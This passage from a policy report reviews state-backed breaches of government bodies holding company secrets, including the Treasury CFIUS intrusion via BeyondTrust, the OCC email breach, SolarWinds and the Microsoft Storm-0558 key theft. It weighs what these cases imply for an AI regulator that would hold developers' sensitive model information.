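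OPM also failed to warn KeyPoint and USIS when it learned of X1 in March 2014, although federal rules required it to tell contractors about new threats immediately. Seymour could not explain why. USIS's chief information officer, Robert Giannetta, said a warning would have let his company protect its data better. An AI developer with secrets on a breached network would need a warning at least as much.

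The stolen manuals may be the most useful part of the case for anyone thinking about AI. Seymour testified that OPM's old technology had thwarted X1 because X1 did not know how to work in it. But X1 stole documents explaining that technology, and within a few months X2 was copying files from an OPM mainframe. The majority staff thought the two intrusions were "likely connected and possibly coordinated". It is plausible that X2 used the manuals, but nobody has shown this in public.

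The manuals at OPM described the agency's own network. A regulator might hold similar documents about developers' networks, such as the developers' answers about how they protect model weights, which the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to collect in 2024. If an intruder used those documents to break into the developers, the regulator would have contributed to the theft of models it never held.

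Other features of the OPM case carry over less well. Many people needed OPM's files every day, and retired employees depended on its systems for their income, which is why Archuleta would not switch them off. A regulator could turn off a few isolated test machines whenever it suspected a break-in. A stolen model also loses value as better ones appear, whereas people cannot change their fingerprints, and Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, thought the OPM files would stay useful to China for as long as the people in them did. But a single document about a training method might be valuable by itself, while OPM's files were worth most in bulk, because a foreign service could search and compare them.

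The biggest difference is that the intruders wanted the personal files OPM held, not company secrets. The breach is good evidence that a state-backed intruder could stay in a poorly defended civilian agency for most of a year and take what it came for, but it is no evidence that such intruders look for company secrets once inside an agency.

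## The Treasury intrusion and the targeting of foreign-investment files

In late 2024, state-backed intruders opened files in a Treasury office that holds company secrets. The office serves the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies led by the Treasury that reviews foreign investments in American companies for threats to national security. The intruders got in through a tool that Treasury technicians used to help staff with their computers.

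### From a supplier's key to Treasury's computers

The software company BeyondTrust sells Remote Support, a service that lets a technician see and control someone else's computer over the internet. Treasury used it for its Departmental Offices, the headquarters staff who work most closely with the secretary.

The Hacker News' *BeyondTrust Zero-Day Breach* (2025) gives the company's account. The intruders used a zero-day in another firm's software, which BeyondTrust did not name, to get into one of BeyondTrust's cloud accounts. There they obtained a key, a secret code that one program uses to prove its identity to another. The key also worked on the separate account that ran Remote Support, and the intruders used it to reset passwords and enter the systems of 17 customers. BeyondTrust found two flaws in its own products during the investigation. SecurityWeek thought the intruders had probably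 used one of them against Treasury, though the company had not said so.

In an affidavit that the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) later released, FBI agent Daniel Smith dated the intrusion to between about 2 September and 6 December 2024. BeyondTrust noticed odd activity on one customer's system on 2 December and cancelled the key three days later, according to Cybersecurity Dive, though Smith dated the key change to 6 December. BeyondTrust warned Treasury on 8 December. By Smith's dates, Treasury learned of the intrusion about 97 days after it began and two days after it ended. The actual delay may be shorter, because Smith's dates could include weeks that the intruders spent inside BeyondTrust before reaching Treasury.

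Treasury called in CISA immediately but did not notify the Senate until 30 December. If it met the seven-day deadline for reporting major incidents, it classified the intrusion as major no earlier than 23 December. It may have spent the two weeks before then identifying the intruders, because under Treasury's policy their identity could determine whether the incident was major.

Treasury's own defences were mostly in the wrong place to stop the intruders. A remote-support tool works only if the agency lets it through the firewall and gives it control of users' machines, so anyone holding the supplier's key can enter by the same route as the help desk, with the same powers. Two-factor login, which might have kept X2 out of OPM in May 2014, protects the accounts an agency manages, but this key was on BeyondTrust's systems. Treasury also couldn't have updated third-party software that it didn't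 run.

Treasury could still have limited the damage. An agency can set a support tool to connect only when a user asks for help, or raise an alarm when a session matches no request. Treasury has not said whether it did either.

The National Law Review reported that BeyondTrust held an authorisation under FedRAMP, the government's security scheme for cloud services, but GBHackers reported that the intrusion did not affect the company's FedRAMP systems. If both are right, Treasury was using a version of the product that FedRAMP had not authorised, and the intrusion provides little evidence about whether FedRAMP's rules work. Attackers have since targeted another BeyondTrust flaw, which CISA added in February 2026 to its list of flaws under active attack (Rapid7, 2026).

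### What the three offices hold

Unnamed officials first revealed which offices the intruders had entered. Three of them told CNN about the CFIUS office, according to Lyngaas's *Chinese hackers breached US government office that assesses foreign investments*. Others told *The Washington Post* about the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Office of Financial Research and the secretary's office, according to KMAJ's *Chinese Hackers Targeted Treasury’s Sanctions Office*.

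CFIUS holds the most company secrets of the three. Companies that want a deal cleared must describe its terms, the American firm's products, sensitive technologies and government contracts, and the foreign investor's owners. They must also supply the American firm's cybersecurity plan if it has one. By law, this information is confidential and exempt from freedom-of-information requests. SiliconANGLE's *Chinese hackers breached US government office that reviews foreign investments* (2025) notes that the committee reviews startup funding rounds as well as acquisitions, so an AI developer that has raised money abroad may already have a file there.

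That makes CFIUS a much closer comparison for an AI regulator than OPM. CFIUS files explain how valuable technology works and how its owner protects it, which is roughly what the Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to know about frontier models in 2024. Debevoise's *Key Takeaways from House Subcommittee Hearing on CFIUS* (2026) records that members of both parties raised China's access to sensitive technology and data at a House hearing in January 2026. An intruder in the committee's files could learn some of the same things without making an investment.

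OFAC administers economic sanctions. Its most sensitive papers are the cases it is preparing against people and companies who could move their money if they found out. It also receives business information from banks, which report the property they freeze, and from companies applying for licences to do deals that sanctions would otherwise forbid. The Office of Financial Research watches for risks to the financial system and collects data from financial firms, including records of their short-term lending to one another.

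### What the intruders opened and what they might have reached

Bloomberg's *Computers of senior US Treasury leaders accessed in hack* (2025), published on 2 January, cited an official who put the number of compromised computers at roughly 100. Two weeks later, *Chinese Hackers Accessed Yellen's Computer in Treasury Breach* (Bleiberg and Tarabay, 2025) cited an internal Treasury report that put the totals at more than 400 laptops and desktops and more than 3,000 files. An unnamed source told Bleiberg and Tarabay that fewer than 50 of the files were on the computer of Janet Yellen, then the Treasury secretary. The intruders had also entered the computers of her deputy, Wally Adeyemo, and of Brad Smith, an acting under secretary.

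| Material | What is publicly known | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Staff usernames and passwords | Intruders accessed them | Treasury report, via Bleiberg and Tarabay |
| Material on CFIUS investigations | Intruders accessed it | Treasury report, via Bleiberg and Tarabay |
| "Law enforcement sensitive" data | Intruders accessed it | Treasury report, via Bleiberg and Tarabay |
| Policy drafts, travel plans, internal messages | Intruders accessed them | Unnamed official, via Bloomberg |
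| Office of Financial Research data | Intruders targeted the office; no account of any files | Unnamed officials, via KMAJ |
| Tax records, company ownership details | Treasury holds them; no account of access | Senators' and representatives' concerns |
| Email and classified systems | Intruders did not get in | Treasury report, via Bleiberg and Tarabay |

The entry on tax and ownership records comes from the protest letter by Tim Scott and French Hill, which the Senate Banking Committee (2024) published. They wrote it the day after Treasury's notice, so they could not yet have known what the intruders had seen.

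In its letter to the Senate, Treasury confirmed only that the intruders had accessed "certain unclassified documents", which does not establish that they copied them. But Bloomberg's sources said the intruders took what they found, and a company whose file they opened would be wise to assume they copied it.

The CFIUS entry matters most, but it is vague. Material on an investigation might be a company's own filing, with a full description of its technology, or an official's notes for a meeting. An "investigation" in the committee's procedure is the second stage of a case, which follows when the first review leaves concerns unresolved. If the report used the word in that sense, the files were about the more contentious deals.

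The number of files is also oddly small, an average of seven or eight per computer. The intruders may have been selective. Alternatively, Treasury staff may keep most of their work on shared drives, leaving little on the disks that the support tool exposed. If so, where staff saved their documents protected companies more than the department's efforts to keep intruders out.

Unlike OPM, Treasury could produce a count of the files within weeks, though it has not published a list of them. It told senators that money from a dedicated cybersecurity fund had given it "access to detailed logs".

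### The sanctions, the charges and the evidence against Yin Kecheng

Treasury's letter blamed China. A spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry called the accusation "unwarranted and groundless". Bleiberg and Tarabay report that investigators identified the hackers as a group that security companies call Silk Typhoon.

On 17 January 2025 OFAC, itself reportedly a victim of the breach, sanctioned Yin Kecheng, a hacker in Shanghai. The announcement, the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon* (2025), ties him to the breach and to China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence service. OFAC sanctioned the company in the title the same day over a separate campaign against telephone and internet providers.

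In March, prosecutors unsealed charges against 12 Chinese nationals, including Yin. Neither of his two indictments is about the Treasury intrusion, though some coverage, such as The Record's *US charges Chinese nationals in cyberattacks on Treasury, dissidents and more*, could suggest that he faces trial for it. One indictment covers intrusions from 2013 to 2015, and the other covers June 2018 to November 2020. The Treasury accusation is in the FBI affidavit, which supported a request to seize web addresses and a server account. The affidavit therefore had to show only probable cause. Officials told The Record that they were still investigating the breach.

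The affidavit includes the reasoning behind its conclusions, which is unusual. Treasury gave the FBI the IP addresses the intruders had used, and these led to rented servers. Some of the servers had been leased through an account opened on 29 September 2024. That account was funded from the same source as two older ones, and the FBI traced the source to an account in Yin's name, with his email address and phone number.

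This is good evidence that Yin's servers took part in the intrusion, but much weaker evidence about who wanted the files. The affidavit describes Yin as a professional who hacks for profit, and Treasury gave no public evidence for his affiliation with the ministry. The intruders' hours are a minor point in favor of the attribution. Treasury's investigators thought they worked outside normal hours to avoid detection, but Shanghai is 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington, so they may have been working ordinary office hours there.

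Yin's business partner was Zhou Shuai, a data broker whom OFAC sanctioned in March. Zhou used i-Soon, a Chinese hacking company whose main customers were the country's security agencies, to sell some of what Yin stole. According to the Justice Department's announcement, reproduced in Flashpoint's *Justice Department Charges 12 Chinese Contract Hackers and Law Enforcement Officers* (2025), those agencies sometimes paid hackers to attack a particular victim. More often, the hackers broke in wherever they could and then looked for something to sell. I-Soon charged about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox.

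### Company secrets or policy?

Most officials who spoke to reporters thought the intruders were seeking information about US policy. Current and former officials told *The Washington Post* that Beijing would be especially interested in which Chinese entities the United States might sanction next, KMAJ reported. The timing supports this view. Yellen had warned in Beijing in April 2024 that Chinese banks risked sanctions if they financed trade that helped Russia's war in Ukraine, so Chinese officials had good reason to want to know whether she meant it. Engadget's *China-linked hackers accessed over 400 US Treasury computers, including Janet Yellen's* adds that many of the machines belonged to senior staff working on sanctions, international affairs and intelligence.

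Lyngaas similarly read the CFIUS breach as a sign of Beijing's interest in an office that can block Chinese investment. A Chinese buyer already knows the terms of its own deal, but if it also knew the officials' objections, it could rewrite the deal to get around them.

The argument that the intruders wanted company secrets rests more on Yin's record than on anything known to have happened at Treasury. The later indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Yin Kecheng*, lists a technology and defence company and a law firm with an intellectual property practice among the alleged victims. On a server linked to Yin, investigators found scans of a conglomerate's folders with names such as "Warship Design Centers". NCIS's *Joint Investigation Leads to Indictments of Chinese Nationals for Computer Hacking Campaign* (2025) also describes the theft of data from technology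 companies and defence contractors for resale. Someone selling that kind of data would recognise the value of a CFIUS filing.

Alternatively, the intruders may have had no preference for particular files. Bloomberg's sources said the intruders seemed to have opportunistically taken whatever was on the disks they could reach, with less stealth than in earlier Chinese campaigns. The support tool served the Departmental Offices, which routinely handle sanctions, foreign investment and international policy, so an intruder who picked machines there at random would still have taken files that suggested an interest in policy.

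We therefore can't infer much from the names of the offices without knowing how many machines in each the intruders could reach. Suppose that CFIUS staff used 5% of the computers that the tool could control. If the intruders had chosen at random, about 20 of the 400 machines would have belonged to CFIUS staff. A count of 100 would suggest that the intruders were looking for them. The 5% and the 100 are hypothetical, but Treasury presumably has the real figures.

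The files the intruders opened would be better evidence of what they wanted. Intruders interested in policy would open risk assessments, draft decisions and cases with a Chinese buyer, while those interested in technology would open the companies' own filings, including those for deals with no Chinese party, such as a Japanese firm buying an American chip designer. Search terms and any orders the hackers received would also help, and the warship folders show that investigators can sometimes recover search terms. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions China-based Hacker* describes requirements, almost certainly from Chinese intelligence, that Zhou appeared to be working from in 2020. They covered telecommunications and border-crossing data, public servants, and people in the media and religious research, but no industrial designs.

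Yet early the next year Zhou brokered the sale of documents from an American defence contractor. He and Yin could also sell material that his government customers hadn't asked for, and the Justice Department says that hackers in this market often sold third parties what the Chinese government didn't want. On the public evidence, policy is the likelier motive for the Treasury intrusion, but the intruders could still have sold a company's file from one of those 400 computers. Intruders who broke into a regulator to read about export controls would likewise have no reason to leave behind its notes on a frontier model.

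## Intrusions at other agencies that hold company secrets

At the US Treasury, intruders opened some files on foreign-investment cases, but nobody has shown that they were looking for a company's technology. The same is true of similar break-ins at other government bodies, except for one in Canada.

### Industrial research in Canada

The National Research Council, the Canadian government's main research organisation, develops and tests products with private companies and helps fund small technology firms. It isn't a regulator, but through this work it holds technical information that its partners have not yet published or patented. On 29 July 2014, the Canadian government announced that a Chinese state-sponsored intruder had broken into the council's network, but it published little of its evidence. China denied the accusation.

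Canada's signals intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment, detected the intrusion. The government did not announce how or when the intruder got in, so it is not publicly known how long the intrusion went undetected. The council cut its network off from other departments, warned its partners, and expected to spend about a year building a replacement.

The extent of the theft became public only in 2022, when a committee of Canadian parliamentarians with access to classified material reported that the intruder had copied more than 40,000 files. These included intellectual property and confidential business information belonging to the council's partners. The intruder had also used the council's network to get into other government bodies. The committee did not name the partner companies or describe any product made with their research.

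### Two US bank regulators

There is less evidence about the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and winds up banks that fail. It keeps examination records and large banks' plans for how they would be wound up. In July 2016, the majority staff of the House Science Committee reported that intruders, probably working for the Chinese government, had compromised FDIC computers in 2010, 2011 and 2013. They got into 10 servers and 12 workstations, including one belonging to Sheila Bair, then the chair.

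The staff drew on a 2013 memo by the FDIC's inspector general, but neither they nor the FDIC published a list of what the intruders copied. The staff were more interested in a possible cover-up, because a witness told them that the FDIC's technology chief had ordered employees to keep quiet about the intrusion so that it would not endanger the next chairman's confirmation. If that is true, the banks could not have found out whether their files were at risk.

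Much more is public about the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a Treasury bureau. It supervises 1,010 institutions, including banks that hold 67% of all US bank assets, according to its *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026). Intruders had access to its email for about 21 months. *Hackers spied on 100 U.S. bank regulators’ emails for over a year* (Murphy and Bleiberg, 2025) reports that, starting in May 2023, they could read roughly 150,000 emails in about 103 accounts. The article cites a draft letter to Congress and two unnamed people.

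In a letter to bank chief executives that April, the OCC (2025) said the intruders had opened staff mailboxes using a service account, which is an account that belongs to software instead of a person. The account had administrator powers, and the OCC did not explain how the intruders had gained control of it. A contractor managed the email system, which ran in Microsoft's cloud, and the OCC said it had since tightened its oversight of the contractor's work.

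Microsoft's security staff noticed the odd traffic on 11 February 2025 and told the OCC, which disabled the account the next day. Discovery took about five times as long as the median Mandiant reported for espionage cases in 2025. As at Treasury two months earlier, a supplier found the intruders before the agency did.

The OCC had better records than OPM had in 2015. In its first public notice, on 26 February, the OCC (2025) said it had analysed all its email logs since 2022. By mid-April, it knew which messages and attachments the intruders had accessed but was still working out what was in them. The February notice had nevertheless mentioned only a "limited number" of accounts and reported no indication of any impact on the financial sector. On 7 April, 54 days after confirming the incident, the OCC decided that it was major, and it told Congress the next day. The draft letter gave the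 likely harm to public confidence as the reason for that decision.

The emails work out to only two or three per account per day, far fewer than senior officials usually get. The intruders may have picked out particular messages or entered some mailboxes late. The OCC presumably knows which, and the answer would help show what the intruders wanted.

No government has publicly said who the OCC intruders were. They read quietly for months and made no ransom demand, which would fit espionage, but a criminal who wanted to trade on unpublished news about banks would also have had reason to stay quiet. In a June 2025 letter to the Treasury secretary, SIFMA (2025), a securities industry association, and three other trade groups cited the OCC and Treasury incidents together as evidence of "nation state attacks", although the public evidence does not establish that a state was behind the OCC intrusion.

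The OCC accepted much of the blame. In the agency's April announcement (OCC, 2025), its acting head, Rodney Hood, referred to "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies". He also promised accountability for "any missed internal findings", which suggests that someone may have spotted the weakness earlier. Yet the OCC's security programme received a level 4 rating, the second highest, in its inspector general's audit for fiscal 2025, the year it discovered the intrusion. An outside firm also found no advanced persistent threat on the agency's on-premises network in April 2025, but the intruders had been in the cloud.

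### What supervisory email contains

Bank examiners write to banks about almost everything they examine. Their correspondence usually includes financial figures, cybersecurity reports and vulnerability assessments, according to *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025). It can also include the contents of National Security Letters, which are secret government demands for information that may name the targets of terrorism and espionage investigations.

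SIFMA's *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026) gives a fuller list of what financial regulators ask for. It includes planned mergers, new product designs, network diagrams, penetration test results, and AI models with their data sources and validation records. A bank's credit-scoring model is worth far less than a frontier model, but an AI regulator would probably ask for similar supporting documents.

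Email also spreads copies of these documents. A bank may upload a file to a secure portal, and an examiner may then download it and email it to six colleagues. That leaves the file in seven mailboxes, including the sender's, where it may stay for years after the examination ends. Lisa Sotto, a privacy lawyer whom Sagalow (2025) interviewed for S&P Global, had hoped that the OCC would move some of its information to a more secure archive, but conceded that it is "extremely difficult" to make sure everything gets moved.

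Examiners' judgements may be more useful to an intruder than the bank's documents, because a bank's security manual describes hundreds of controls, most of which work, while an examiner might identify in an email the few that don't. The same would be true of messages between AI testers about which of a developer's safeguards had failed.

The OCC confirmed that the intruders had accessed supervisory information banks had provided. Robertson and colleagues reported that, as of mid-April, it had not told the banks whether this included anything about their cybersecurity. CyberScoop's *Treasury bureau notifies Congress that email hack was a ‘major’ cybersecurity incident* describes the incident as a theft of sensitive information, while the OCC's announcements refer to unauthorised access. The difference matters little to a bank, because an intruder who has read an email about a weak control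 can exploit the weakness without keeping a copy.

### How the banks responded

JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon stopped sharing information with the OCC electronically. Bank of America did the same, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Banking Dive cited. SIFMA and the other trade groups wrote that firms had disconnected from the OCC under the procedures they use for risky suppliers. Some firms were still reconnecting in June, about two months later.

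Poor communication made things worse. Some banks learned how serious the breach was only from Bloomberg's coverage in April. The trade groups also complained that some examiners kept asking for sensitive files through the usual channels while headquarters was still investigating the breach.

Citigroup kept sending information to the OCC. Robertson and colleagues point out that it was under closer oversight than its peers because of an OCC consent order, a binding agreement to fix past failings. Banking Dive's source said instead that Citigroup had not been sending classified information by email. If the consent order was the reason, banks under closer oversight were less free to protect themselves from the regulator's security failures.

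The OCC said that its on-site examiners could still see what they needed, so it seems to have lost mainly the convenience of having its own copies. But on-site work is slower, and specialists at headquarters can't easily compare banks if each bank's files stay in its own building. David Weber, a former OCC enforcement lawyer, told Robertson and colleagues that the banks' move signalled "a fundamental breakdown of the examination authority of the OCC", but that seems too strong.

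The banks' motives were probably mixed as well. The trade groups' letter asked for fewer and better-coordinated examinations. It also complained that a quarter of examiners' follow-up requests duplicated those of other agencies, which banks could have said before anyone hacked the OCC. The breach gave the industry a much better argument for something it already wanted, and AI developers would have the same incentive to use a regulator's breach this way.

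AI developers might also be able to withdraw more completely than banks. A national bank must submit to examination, so it could only change how the OCC saw its files, while a developer that shares unreleased models under a voluntary agreement could stop sharing them. An agency that relied on such agreements could lose access to unreleased models across the industry after one bad breach, even if the intruders had taken nothing of value.

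### The regulators' new terms

Moving from email to a dedicated portal did not remove the risk. In February 2026, a researcher acting in good faith reported a flaw in BankNet, the portal that banks use to communicate with the OCC. The OCC took the portal and related systems offline, including the one for large files. It fixed the flaw within a day, reviewed months of logs and concluded that nobody else had got in and no data had left (OCC, 2026). The OCC had asked Mandiant and CrowdStrike to assess BankNet after the email breach, so either they missed this flaw or it appeared later.

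In July 2026, the three main federal bank regulators, the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC, promised in their *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026) to let banks identify highly sensitive documents, such as network diagrams and detailed penetration test results. Examiners would then consider reading those documents at the bank or on the bank's own systems, or accepting summaries, to reduce what the agencies collect and store. An American Bankers Association official was "encouraged" by this, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies promise new approach for handling sensitive information* (2026).

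The banks got less than they had asked for. Examiners can still decide they need a document for their records, and the statement gives banks no legal rights. The trade groups had also wanted the agencies to purge the highly sensitive files they already held, and the statement does not mention deletion. So the new approach may reduce what the next intruder finds without removing the files that have built up over the years.

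The promise to warn banks is also weaker than the press release suggests. The Federal Reserve's press release, *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information* (2026), promises notice within 72 hours of discovery. In the statement itself, the 72 hours begin only once the agency has reason to believe there was a compromise and "determines the banks affected". The OCC was still trying to determine which banks were affected two months after it found the intruders in 2025. It would have had to warn the banks by mid-February under the press release's wording, but could have waited until after April under the statement's.

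Some firms already go further than the new policy and refuse to give regulators certain files at all, SIFMA reports in its 2026 framework, which is based on a survey and discussions with financial institutions. SIFMA recommends that penetration test results and detailed network diagrams never leave the firm. It does not say that these refusals began with the OCC breach, and some may be older, but firms can now cite an industry document when they refuse.

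### Chemical plants and sealed court filings

Intruders broke into CISA, the government's civilian cyber defence agency, in January 2024. The agency ran an online tool in which chemical plants described their dangerous chemicals, their vulnerabilities and their plans for keeping attackers out. The intruders got in through a remote-access product made by Ivanti and returned several times over two days. CISA found them on 26 January, three days after they first entered and a week after it had ordered other agencies to protect themselves against flaws in the same product.

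CISA found no evidence of exfiltration. It had encrypted the files and said that the intruders' type of access did not expose the keys. OPM's director had doubted that encryption would have helped in OPM's own breach, but CISA's case shows that it can help when the intruder has not reached the keys. CISA still warned the plants that the intruders might have accessed their files, and treated the incident as major because it may have affected more than 100,000 people.

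CISA did not name an attacker. Security companies linked the earliest attacks on the Ivanti product to Chinese spies, but by 23 January the flaws had been public for almost two weeks and many other hackers were using them. CISA's legal authority to run the chemical programme had lapsed the previous July, so the intruders reached files that CISA had kept for almost six months after losing the power to demand them.

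Federal courts hold company secrets that are filed in lawsuits between companies. In a patent or trade secret case, a judge may let the parties file technical documents under seal, which hides them from the public but does not protect them if someone breaks into the courts' filing system. In January 2021, soon after the discovery of the SolarWinds supplier compromise, the courts disclosed an apparent compromise of that system. In 2022, the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, Jerrold Nadler, said that three hostile foreign actors, whom he did not name, had attacked the courts' document system in early 2020.

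IBTimes UK's *Chinese Cyberattack on FBI Systems Reveals Sensitive Surveillance Processes in Ongoing Investigations* (2026) mentions that the system was breached again in the summer of 2025, by suspected Russian-linked hackers. They reportedly tried to alter records in cases involving Russian government suspects, which would suggest they were more interested in criminal cases than in corporate disputes. The courts have not published a list of the sealed documents the intruders saw, so a company with trade secrets in a sealed filing can't rule out that they read it.

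The courts responded by moving some of their most sensitive documents off the network. From 2021, they told parties to deliver these on paper or on a secure device, and after the 2025 intrusion some courts extended this to more sealed filings. The courts still hold the documents but lose the convenience of a networked copy, which may be acceptable for a few hundred pages that a judge reads once.

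### Where theft of company secrets is shown

| Body | Time to discovery | Public evidence about company material | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Research Council (Canada) | Not public | Theft shown, including partners' intellectual property | China, by the Canadian government |
| FDIC | Unclear; compromises in 2010, 2011 and 2013 | Theft possible; no list of files | Probably China, by congressional staff |
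| OCC | About 21 months | Access to banks' information shown; purpose unknown | None |
| CISA chemical files | Three days | Access possible; no sign of exfiltration | None |
| Federal courts | Not public | Access possible; affected sealed filings not public | Foreign actors in 2020, by a committee chairman; Russia suspected in 2025 |

The Canadian case is the only one in which public evidence shows that a state took companies' technical secrets from a government body. Intruders at the OCC reached confidential business information, but they may not have worked for a state and may not have wanted the information for commercial reasons. In the other three cases, commercial theft is possible but has not been established.

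No public account traces later competitive harm to any of these intrusions, including the Canadian one. This is weaker reassurance than it may seem, because to trace such harm a company would have to know that an intruder had taken its file, recognise its own work in a rival's product and rule out other ways the rival could have got it. Most of the companies in these cases could not have known that their files had been taken, because the agencies either did not know which files the intruders had taken or did not publish what they knew. A bank that lost a deal because a competitor had read its plans would probably never connect the loss to an intrusion into an examiner's mailbox.

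The cases also don't show how often such thefts happen, because they include only intrusions that somebody discovered and disclosed, and nobody has counted the agencies that have kept similar files safe. If each of 100 agencies had a 2% chance of a serious breach per year, there would be about two cases a year, and the headlines could easily make all 100 look hopeless. But if agencies miss or conceal most intrusions, the true rate could be much higher than the public cases suggest.

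The Canadian case may differ from the others partly because of what the agencies held. A bank's examination file is useful mainly to someone who wants to know about that bank, perhaps to attack it or trade against it. The research council's files contained technology that another country's companies could use. Frontier model weights and training methods are much more like the council's files, so an AI regulator would probably be a more attractive target for a state that wanted the technology than the US bank regulators' cases suggest.

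## Break-ins through shared suppliers at SolarWinds and Microsoft

A supplier's failure can expose an agency that runs its own network well. Intruders entered Treasury through BeyondTrust's support tool in 2024, and two earlier operations of the same kind were much larger. In 2020 Russian intruders reached nine federal agencies through a software update from SolarWinds, and in 2023 Chinese intruders read State and Commerce department email with a key stolen from Microsoft. A careful agency could have stopped the SolarWinds intrusion, but even the most careful agency could only have detected the Microsoft one.

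### The tampered SolarWinds update

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sold Orion, a program that many federal agencies used to monitor their networks and manage the devices on them. A program like this needs wide access, so an intruder who controls it starts with far more power than one who has taken over an ordinary employee's computer. The intruders broke into SolarWinds as early as January 2019, according to *Cybersecurity* (2022), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

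The intruders added code to Orion's updates, which SolarWinds then sent to its customers as trusted patches. Installing the update opened a back door, so agencies that updated promptly, as they are supposed to, let the intruders in. In his testimony as acting director of CISA, *Understanding and Responding to the SolarWinds Supply Chain Attack*, Wales (2021) distinguished "exposed" organisations from "compromised" ones. Nearly 18,000 organisations were exposed because they received the tampered update. A much smaller number were compromised, meaning that the intruders used the back door to go further into their systems.

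*U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies* (Fox, 2021) reports that the victims were nine agencies and about 100 companies, or roughly 0.6% of the organisations exposed. The percentage is approximate because Wales said some victims had lost Microsoft email to the intruders before the back door existed, and nobody knew how the intruders had got in.

The White House announced the number of agencies without naming them. The departments of Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice and the Treasury acknowledged breaches, and press reports added the State Department, NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Institutes of Health. Several of these hold company secrets, such as the aircraft makers' design data at the Federal Aviation Administration, but officials have not said whether the intruders opened any company's filings. Wales thought that in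 many cases the intruders mainly wanted sensitive but unclassified communications. Once inside an agency's network, they abused the system that confirms users' identities to read email in Microsoft's cloud.

In April 2021 the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2021) formally blamed the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, and said the intelligence agencies had "high confidence" in that judgement. Russia denied it. Britain backed the finding, while the European Commission blamed Russia without naming the service, according to The Record's *White House formally blames Russian intelligence service SVR for SolarWinds hack*. The White House's attribution was more specific than the one Treasury gave senators in 2024, but the announcement did not include supporting evidence.

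### Why government sensors missed it

FireEye, a security company that then owned Mandiant, discovered the operation in December 2020 while investigating a break-in to its own network. By then the intruders had been active for at least 15 months. Congress had spent billions of dollars on the government's EINSTEIN warning system and a companion programme, and senators wanted to know why a private firm had found the intruders before the government did.

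EINSTEIN checked traffic at the edges of agency networks for signs of known attacks, so it missed this new one. The intruders also moved between servers inside the United States, where their traffic attracted less suspicion. CyberScoop's *Feds aren't well prepared to spot SolarWinds-style hacks at agencies* adds that more than 90% of the traffic was encrypted, which hid most of its content from EINSTEIN. Commercial products that look for unusual behaviour also missed the intruders, CISA (2021) told Senator Ron Wyden in a letter that June. EINSTEIN became useful only after investigators knew what to look for, when its traffic records helped CISA find agencies that might be victims.

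Wyden also asked whether an ordinary firewall would have stopped the attack. The back door had to contact its controllers over the internet for instructions. SolarWinds' chief executive had told Wyden's office that Orion servers had no need to connect to unknown machines, and both the NSA and NIST already advised agencies to block any traffic they did not need. CISA agreed that blocking all outgoing connections would have neutralised the malware. It had seen networks that blocked them, and the intruders got no further there.

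Those examples are weaker evidence than they look, because the intruders followed up on fewer than one in a hundred exposed networks anyway. The reasoning about the firewall is still sound, since an agency with that setting would have been safe from this back door without knowing that anything was wrong with the update. CISA cautioned that some agencies could not work with the setting and that it would not stop every kind of intrusion. CISA had not ordered agencies to use it because their needs differed too much. An AI regulator could use it more easily, at least on a machine used only for testing models, which has little reason to contact the internet.

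Vetting suppliers would probably have helped less. In 2020 none of 23 agencies had fully adopted the recommended practices for managing supplier risk, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2021). Those practices probably wouldn't have revealed code that SolarWinds had missed in its own product, although they might have prompted agencies to limit what Orion could reach.

Within 72 hours of CISA's order of 13 December, every civilian agency that had reported using an affected version of Orion had taken it offline. Finding out what the intruders had done was much harder. The House Oversight Committee's *Chairwoman Maloney Issues Statement on GAO Audit of Federal Agency Response* (2022) quotes GAO's finding that six agencies had too few records to determine what had happened on their networks. Some agencies kept logs for 90 or 180 days and others kept none.

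Officials were also too optimistic about the clean-up. In the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials* (2021) that March, they said they expected all nine agencies to finish by the end of the month independent checks that the intruders were gone. CISA was still helping several agencies remove them in June, and GAO warned the following January that the intruders might have kept undetected access.

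### How a stolen key opened government mailboxes

Agencies could do less about the Microsoft theft of 2023, because the intruders never needed to enter their networks. The State and Commerce Departments kept their email in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. When a user logs in to such a service, the provider's identity system issues a token, or digital pass, and signs it with a secret key. The mail service checks the signature and opens the mailbox. Anyone with the signing key can forge tokens for other people's accounts and skip the login, so strong passwords and two-factor login are no defence.

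A China-linked group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 had one of these keys. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a panel of US officials and private experts, traces the key's power to two mistakes. First, Microsoft did not retire the key, which it had created in 2016 for consumer accounts, in March 2021 as planned. The company replaced such keys by hand, and it stopped doing so that year after a major outage linked to the process. Second, a software flaw let a consumer key open the mailboxes of businesses and governments. Together, these mistakes let Storm-0558 get into essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

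The group used this access on few targets, which Microsoft thought was to avoid detection. From at least mid-May 2023, it entered the mail of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, and it downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The victims included Gina Raimondo, the Commerce secretary, and Nicholas Burns, the ambassador to China.

These targets suggest an interest in policy, as did those at Treasury. Some of the State Department accounts belonged to people preparing the secretary of state's visit to Beijing that June. Raimondo's department administered export controls on advanced technology, including the limits on chips for China introduced in October 2022, and she was due to visit China in August. The Cyber Safety Review Board did not describe what the intruders read at Commerce, so they may have incidentally seen companies' information.

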